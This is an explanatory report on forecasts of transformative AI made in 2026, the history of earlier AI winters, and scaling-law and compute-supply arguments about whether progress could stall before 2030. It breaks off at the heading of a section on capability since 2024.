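# Forecasts of transformative AI, and whether an AI winter could delay it

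## What transformative AI, timelines and AI winters are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasters expect it within a few years, largely because they expect companies to keep rapidly buying more computing power and training larger models with it. But funding for AI research and interest in it have collapsed before. Researchers call such a collapse an AI winter, and they usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Another winter could push the forecast dates back, as could some milder events that are often called AI winters too.

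Unlike transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes AGI as AI that can think and learn like a human across many tasks. A stricter definition requires AI to match people at nearly all cognitive work. A system could meet the loose definition years before the strict one, so a date for AGI means little without the definition used. AGI would also not necessarily be transformative. A machine that can do an office worker's job as well as a person but costs far more to run would not change the economy much.

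### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates, but people usually quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone.

The median date of a forecast can barely change even when the risk of a long delay doubles. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that progress continues and transformative AI arrives in 2032, and a 20% probability that progress stalls and it arrives in 2045. The median is 2032. If the forecaster doubles the chance of a stall to 40%, the median is still 2032, although the average date is more than two and a half years later. Once the chance of a stall passes 50%, the median jumps to 2045. Real forecasts are smoother than this, but the same effect can occur.

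### Compute and the measures of progress

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI. People measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). Developers produce a model by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers or more. In a training run, computers feed data through the network and repeatedly adjust those numbers to reduce its errors. Large runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers.

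A scaling law is an empirical pattern in which a model's error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Each tenfold increase in compute typically removes about the same fraction of the error that training can still eliminate. If that fraction were 11%, for example, the first 11% cut would take ten times the original compute and the second would take a hundred times. Steady progress therefore requires compute to keep multiplying, so a high but constant budget is not enough.

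Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to get the same result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from these improvements. If a company uses five times as much compute as before, and its researchers have found methods that get the same result with a third of the operations, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold.

A time horizon comes closer to measuring what a model can do. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI, and work out the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. With a four-hour horizon, the AI succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes itself.

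### The disputed winter of the 1970s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to perform every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh recalls this prediction in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, and describes how few funders the field relied on. Most of the money came from ARPA, later DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. By some accounts the agency spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined. Most of its AI funding went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or fixed deliverables. Such support could disappear quickly, as American funding for machine translation research did after a damning expert review in 1966.

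Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, faced a growing number of applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists.

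After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the nervous system, had produced respectable work, though less than their practitioners had hoped. The third was a "bridge" between them, made up of general research centered on building robots. Lighthill found this category the most disappointing and thought it had the weakest case for funding. The survey's main technical criticism was that programs ran into the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine facts or moves grows too fast for any computer to search through them. With ten options at each step, a ten-step plan has ten billion versions. Programs succeeded when their makers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill's example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of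 chemicals from laboratory measurements.

British academics and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. It is less clear how far Lighthill's survey caused this, because the council may have already wanted the conclusions he reached. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses archives to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) calls that steer quite strong. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM argues that the survey's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

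There is little evidence of an AI winter in the United States in the 1970s. Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. (The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates this to 1969, Haigh to 1973.) DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, and began to demand interim reports and tangible results. Yet according to the National Research Council, the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". Haigh reports that the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining takes little commitment, and membership is weak evidence about laboratory budgets. But together with the funding record,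 this growth suggests that there was no worldwide winter in the 1970s, only a collapse in Britain and closer supervision in the United States.

### Expert systems and the bust of the late 1980s

Lighthill had criticized general AI for depending on human knowledge, and the next boom was built on it. An expert system consists of if-then rules and a separate program, the inference engine, that chains them to reach a conclusion. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, wrote candidate rules, ran test cases and corrected the rules that led to mistakes. The most famous system was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC reported that XCON and a sister system cut its costs by over $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

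By 1985 investment in expert systems was about $1 billion a year, according to Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*. Governments also invested in AI. Japan had launched its Fifth Generation project, which American researchers presented as an economic threat. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion program whose goals included a self-driving land vehicle. US federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

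*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years. In his worst case, autonomous vehicles would fail to drive, every startup would go under, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. Some colleagues were already calling this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

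Much of that came true. The crash was clearest in the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language used for most AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and others came to outperform them and cost far less. Product revenue at Symbolics, a leading maker, fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988, according to *Symbolics*, a company history on MIT's course website. Buyers of expert systems found that the software, which was meant to replace experts, needed other experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Such systems also failed on cases just outside their rules and could not learn.

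Public funding was slower to fall. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its attention to high-performance computing. Its spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, but total federal AI funding still rose slightly that year. The usual date for the end of the winter is 1993, but Haigh describes a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

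Much of the research survived, often under another name. Speech recognition kept improving under Strategic Computing while other projects disappointed. Database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. The number of US patents issued each year in AI, expert systems and neural networks grew from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996. Work on neural networks continued under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and eventually became the deep learning behind today's models. The winter may even have helped this work. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas.

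### What historians blame

Exaggerated promises appear in every account of AI winters, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Haigh points out that companies had always sold computers with futuristic hype, and that overoptimistic predictions about graphics and databases from the same years eventually came true. AI's early methods, by contrast, fell short of what Simon had promised, and the field had almost no commercial products to attract other backers when a government agency lost patience.

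Expert systems did have customers, so their failure needs a different explanation. Haigh explains it by comparing them with relational databases, the kind that Oracle sells. Both began as bold ideas that seemed impractical, then moved from admired prototypes to startups with close ties to universities. But databases became standard in large companies, while most buyers of expert systems never developed the skills to use them well. Senator adds that the systems often automated only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnoses saves little time. Budget politics also played some part, through the Vietnam-era restrictions and then the cuts of the Reagan years.

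Goldman, drawing on the journalist Jeremy Kahn, says AI winters have usually followed disillusionment among the people paying for AI. The cause was sometimes research that exposed a method's limits, sometimes failed adoption, and most often both. On this reading, the thing to watch in any boom is whether customers get back more than they spend.

### Winter, flat spending and slowdown

People use "AI winter" loosely for at least three different events: a fall in investment, investment that stays flat from one year to the next, and a slowdown in which spending and compute keep growing, but at a lower rate than before. A forecast needs a numerical definition, and a workable one is a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. Senator describes a similar range, from booms that end in disillusionment to those that deflate gently into "realism".

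An invented case shows how much the differences matter. Suppose that yearly spending has been doubling and has just reached 100.

| What happens next | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling continues | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Slowdown to 20% growth | 120 | 144 | 173 | 437 |
| Flat spending | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| AI winter | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

In the slowdown, spending still sets a record every year, but the industry invests only 31% of what it would have in the boom, compared with 21% under flat spending and 11% in the winter. Scaling laws are multiplicative, so the ratios matter, and the drop from boom to slowdown (a factor of 3.2) is slightly larger than the drop from slowdown to winter (2.9). These calculations leave out falling chip prices, and spending cannot keep doubling forever. Still, even if a crash is unlikely, compute may not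 keep growing at its old pace.

Flat spending also differs from a halt. Most of the money is capital expenditure, which buys lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips. A company that spends the same sum every year still adds new chips to the ones it has, at least until the old ones wear out.

A stall in capability is a period of years in which AI stops improving or improves far more slowly than before. Any of the three events could cause one by leaving developers short of compute. A stall could also happen while spending is at its peak, for example if useful training data ran out or current methods reached their limit. But funding can disappear without a stall, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and existing chips keep running.

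The effect of each of these events on a forecast depends on how likely it is in the coming years and how far it would move the dates for transformative AI. A likely slowdown that would delay transformative AI by two years could matter more than an improbable winter that would delay it by five.

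## The dates forecasters give and what they assume

Several prominent forecasts made in 2026 put a major AI milestone before the end of 2030, while a panel of experts surveyed that spring gave 2050 for a harder one. The dates differ partly because they are for different milestones. Most of the forecasts are for abilities, such as doing AI research without human help, rather than for the economic effects that define transformative AI. Some forecasters also assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down.

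### Milestones and dates

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, defines an Automated Coder as AI that codes well enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were forecasting the other two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and expected them much sooner than before.

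Two founders of Google DeepMind forecast AGI but mean different things by it. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which very few humans could do. Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an easier target, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Legg gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

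Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, said in March 2026 that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends" (quoted in Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). His reason was that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, which is a weaker claim than having evidence for a particular date. In November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slowed development (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

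Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, forecasts when AI could do all of AI research and development. In July, Wiblin moved the expected date about a year earlier after reviewing seven pieces of evidence from the first half of the year, including AI companies' revenue and AI's poor results at running real shops.

Two other forecasts give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a deliberately simple model from a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and people with an outstanding record of predicting events, known as superforecasters. AI researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), also has a later median date than most.

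| Forecaster, month in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 | Model with 8 parameters |
| Christiano, March | Transformative AI | 1 to 4 years fits existing trends | Judgment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), assuming it comes this century | Survey |
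| Wiblin, July | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, mid-2030s still possible | Judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Model, then judgment |
| Hassabis, October | AGI (full range of human cognitive abilities) | Within two to three years | Judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolations and model |
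| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Extrapolations and model |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Judgment |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Provisional estimate |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Judgment |

The panel's dates are much later than the rest, partly because of the question it was asked. AI has to beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation where that happens. The question also assumes that the milestone comes this century, which makes the panel's dates earlier by excluding any probability the panelists gave to a later date or to never. Their unconditional medians would be later still. The panel also answered before the November evidence from Anthropic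 that led several other forecasters to revise their dates.

A forecaster with a late median can still be concerned about the next few years. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

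### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group's model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and then how soon AI companies will reach that amount. It originally based the first estimate on time horizons. Nobody knows how long a time horizon would let a company do without human engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. METR found that changing the model's setting for this could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with Lifland's 4.5 also moved Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028.

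In August the group added two alternatives to time horizons. One is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. The other, which they trust most, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

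Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views. More important for the effect of a slowdown, each method estimates only how much effective compute is required, and all three use the same forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so slower growth would delay all three dates.

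### The uplift model worked through

The group also offers a version of the uplift method simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus one, which is the part that AI adds, and assumes that it grows exponentially. The time to an Automated Coder is then:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take it to 16, and about 4.25 take it to 19. At five months each, that is 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. Changing the inputs gives these dates:

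| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 | March 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | 66 | February 2032 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months, because exponential growth makes up the difference quickly. The doubling time matters most. If it is 10 months instead of five, the wait doubles and the date comes 21 months later.

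A serious slowdown would also produce a doubling time of roughly 10 months. In the full model, uplift minus one grows by about the same factor each time effective compute grows by a given factor, so if effective compute took twice as long to double, uplift minus one would too. A slowdown in chip purchases alone would have a smaller effect, because better algorithms also raise effective compute.

The evidence for both current inputs is thin. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. The doubling time comes mainly from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The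 two figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier one is a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly because the later model was above Anthropic's usual trend and partly out of deference to colleagues.

Any uplift threshold also has the problem that a tool can make engineers twenty times faster and still be useless without them. Compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions, save programmers a great deal of work, but no company would fire its programmers rather than give up its compilers. To count as an Automated Coder, AI has to do the whole job, including the parts that engineers now do between its turns. High uplift makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

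### Reality against the AI 2027 scenario

Another way to forecast is to write a detailed scenario and later measure how far reality has fallen behind it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which AI companies automate coding by the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later.

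In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and gave each a pace of progress. A pace of 50% means reality moved half as fast as the scenario. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%, and by July had raised it to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

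The scenario allowed 1.75 years from its publication in April 2025 to the automation of coding. At 75% of that pace, the same progress would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. The full range of 70% to 90% gives dates from about March to October 2027, and a pace of 60% would give a date in early 2028.

This calculation assumes that progress keeps the same pace relative to the scenario, which speeds up toward the end. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow, so they thought a simple projection would give too early a date if it left out any help from AI. The average also hides how much further coding uplift, the measure most closely tied to automating coding, was behind the scenario than the other measures. This was partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

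### The November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the AI Futures Project to estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The *AI 2027* scenario had placed that speedup five months later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues responded with several new forecasts of when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent trends in various ways gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In the runs of their existing model where AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

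The February date deserves less weight than the others. The chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4% in the August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the fastest of the three authors'. Keeping only the runs that match that speedup means keeping the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test. The group accepts that the model was wrong but has not settled why. Also requiring the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 times in May makes the dates later.

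Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though some did not move as far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were reacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

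The speed of these revisions is a reason for caution, because forecasts that change this much on a few months of news could move later just as quickly if progress faltered. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then to November 2027 by August. A year earlier, according to Wiblin, many experts had been moving their dates later.

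### Which stalls the forecasts leave out

Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would happen or what could happen. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The forecasters then agreed to make their forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible".

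The forecast assumes no government limits on training, no international pause, and no decision by AI companies to hold back. Any of these could delay transformative AI by years without changing the published dates. The forecast does include technical causes of a stall: useful training data could run out, better algorithms could become harder to find, or chip factories could fail to expand fast enough.

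It is less clear whether the condition excludes an AI winter. Read literally, it does, because companies that lose their funding are no longer going as fast as the technology allows. Yet the model's forecast of compute depends on how much companies will invest, and Halstead noted that the investment figures behind it dated from December and now seemed too low. The November forecasts use a narrower condition, that there is no substantial *deliberate* slowdown. A market crash is not deliberate, so those forecasts should already allow for one. But neither update gives a probability for a crash or shows how one would change the dates.

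The authors' disagreement about technical stalls shows at the late end of their August forecasts. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, but his date for a 90% chance is October 2070. Halstead's date for a 90% chance is January 2050. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines*, which Wiblin lists among the relevant analyses, is named after wide ranges like these.

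A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the excluded events. For example, Halstead gives a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030. If there is a one-in-four chance that an excluded event prevents the milestone until after that date, the overall chance falls to 45%. The median then moves past January 2030, more than a year later than Halstead's published median of January 2029.

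### Whether organizations or research will set the pace

All of these corrections concern when AI gains an ability. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how soon AI has its effects. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and do not expect a winter.

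Their argument is persuasive because better models remove little of the work of using them. A company still has to redesign jobs, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and find ways to check the AI's output. Most buyers of expert systems struggled with this kind of work in the 1980s. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended work, and much of organizations' work is open-ended.

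Adoption figures partly support this view. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

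The McKinsey figure is the most informative because it did not rise while the models improved a great deal. But it is a crude measure, since a company counts the same whether AI has raised its profit slightly or doubled it. Growing benefits at companies that already report some would therefore not show up. The Census figure similarly does not measure how intensively a business uses AI.

People who expect AI to automate research before other work reply that slow adoption in the wider economy matters little at that stage. A few AI companies do the research, and they already use AI heavily. Claude writes 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Wiblin. These companies do not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganize. If their research produces far more capable AI, adoption could also become easier, since employers would not have to redesign a job as much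 for a system that learns it the way a new employee does.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 against a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no transformation. Patel largely accepts the reader's observation, saying that today's models cannot simply take over white-collar jobs because they lack basic abilities to learn. The forecast depends instead on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. On this account, the slow adoption of current models is poor evidence about how fast companies would adopt their successors.

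The reply assumes that AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at other work. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of faster research at Anthropic cannot establish this. AI may need data from medicine, management or law that no amount of work inside an AI company would supply. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. A forecaster could therefore expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but transformative AI much later.

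The two views also differ on how much a stall in capability would delay transformative AI. If AI research sets the pace, a two-year stall causes a delay of about two years. If adoption by organizations sets the pace, they could spend those two years learning to use the models they already have, and the economic effects might arrive only a little later. But slow adoption could also help cause a stall, because AI companies need growing revenue from customers to keep paying for more chips.

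## The case from scaling that a stall is unlikely

Most short timelines rest on an argument about scaling, which has four steps:

1. AI becomes more capable in a predictable way as developers put more compute and data into it.
2. Developers can keep increasing both at about the recent pace until around 2030.
3. AI will therefore keep becoming more capable until around 2030.
4. That increase will be enough to produce transformative AI.

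Only the first three steps are needed to show that a stall is unlikely. Experiments support the link between inputs and capability, and detailed estimates of power and chip supply suggest that the inputs can keep growing. The fourth step, that the resulting capability will be enough for transformative AI, is the weakest because nobody knows how much capability that takes.

### How error falls as models grow

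Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the models' errors:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
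- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and a are constants for the error that comes from having too small a model. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b are the same constants for the error that comes from having too little data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants were wrong, mainly because the fitting software had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

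L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The first row of this table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and the other rows apply it to larger versions of Chinchilla. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
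| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1x | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100x | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000x | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100x | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and cuts the removable error by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. The next hundredfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable error by another 56%. In the last row, the whole hundredfold increase goes into a larger model, and the loss falls less because the error from limited data stays the same. The loss would never drop below 1.892, however large that model became, so compute cannot fully make up for a shortage of data.

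The pattern has passed some tests. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher, an earlier model, would have been better with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. They built Chinchilla to check this, and it outperformed Gopher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but this made no meaningful difference to the results.

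Long extrapolations are riskier than short ones. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that cut the error from 9.8 to 1.6 in one test of predictions far outside the fitted range. In another test, the two formulas had almost the same error. Forecasts for 2030 extrapolate compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so the choice of formula could matter.

### What lower error leaves open

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can repair a program or plan an experiment. In the table, a hundred times more compute raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 15.2%. Those two figures aren't enough to work out what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

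Small gains in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time completes 61%. Wiblin gives this as the reason coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. More compute and data made errors at each step rarer, until programmers found it quicker to hand over a whole task than to do it themselves. The loss did not indicate when that would happen.

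A forecaster therefore needs separate evidence of how abilities change with scale, and most of it comes from benchmarks.

### Whether compute can keep growing until 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow. For comparison, training GPT-4 probably took about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros).

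| Constraint | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Electricity across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | A minimum time for each training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

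Latency limits scaling because a network has to finish one batch of data and adjust its parameters before starting the next. Extra chips allow bigger batches, but past a certain size, bigger batches help less and less. A large enough model would take too long to train however many chips its developer owned.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, an increase about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

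The power needed for training grows much more slowly than the compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4e25 FLOP, on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

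If the pessimistic estimate for a US network were right, the limit would be 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the central conclusion. At fourfold growth a year, a shortage that severe would end the trend only about 20 months earlier, in about 2028.

The conclusion is still a forecast, and most of the growth it predicts has yet to happen. If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use 1e27 to 4e27 FLOP, and 2e29 FLOP is 50 to 200 times that amount. The computing power of newly sold chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the 2024 study mostly set aside whether companies would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

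Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, takes investment into account. If trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters that cost about $200 billion each. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before then. It considered three causes of a departure from the trend most credible:

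- a change in how society coordinates AI development, for example if investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly
- shortages of chips or energy for AI clusters
- a change in how companies produce AI, for example if AI automates much of the research

An AI winter would be an example of the first cause. The last would probably speed AI up.

Even without any of these, the trend cannot last far beyond 2030. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total stock of AI computing power was growing only 2.3-fold. Training compute could grow faster than the stock because one run used just 2.5% of it, but at those rates a single run would need all of it within five to seven years. The case from scaling therefore applies only to this decade, and someone who expects transformative AI to take until 2040 cannot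 rely on it.

### Capability since 2024

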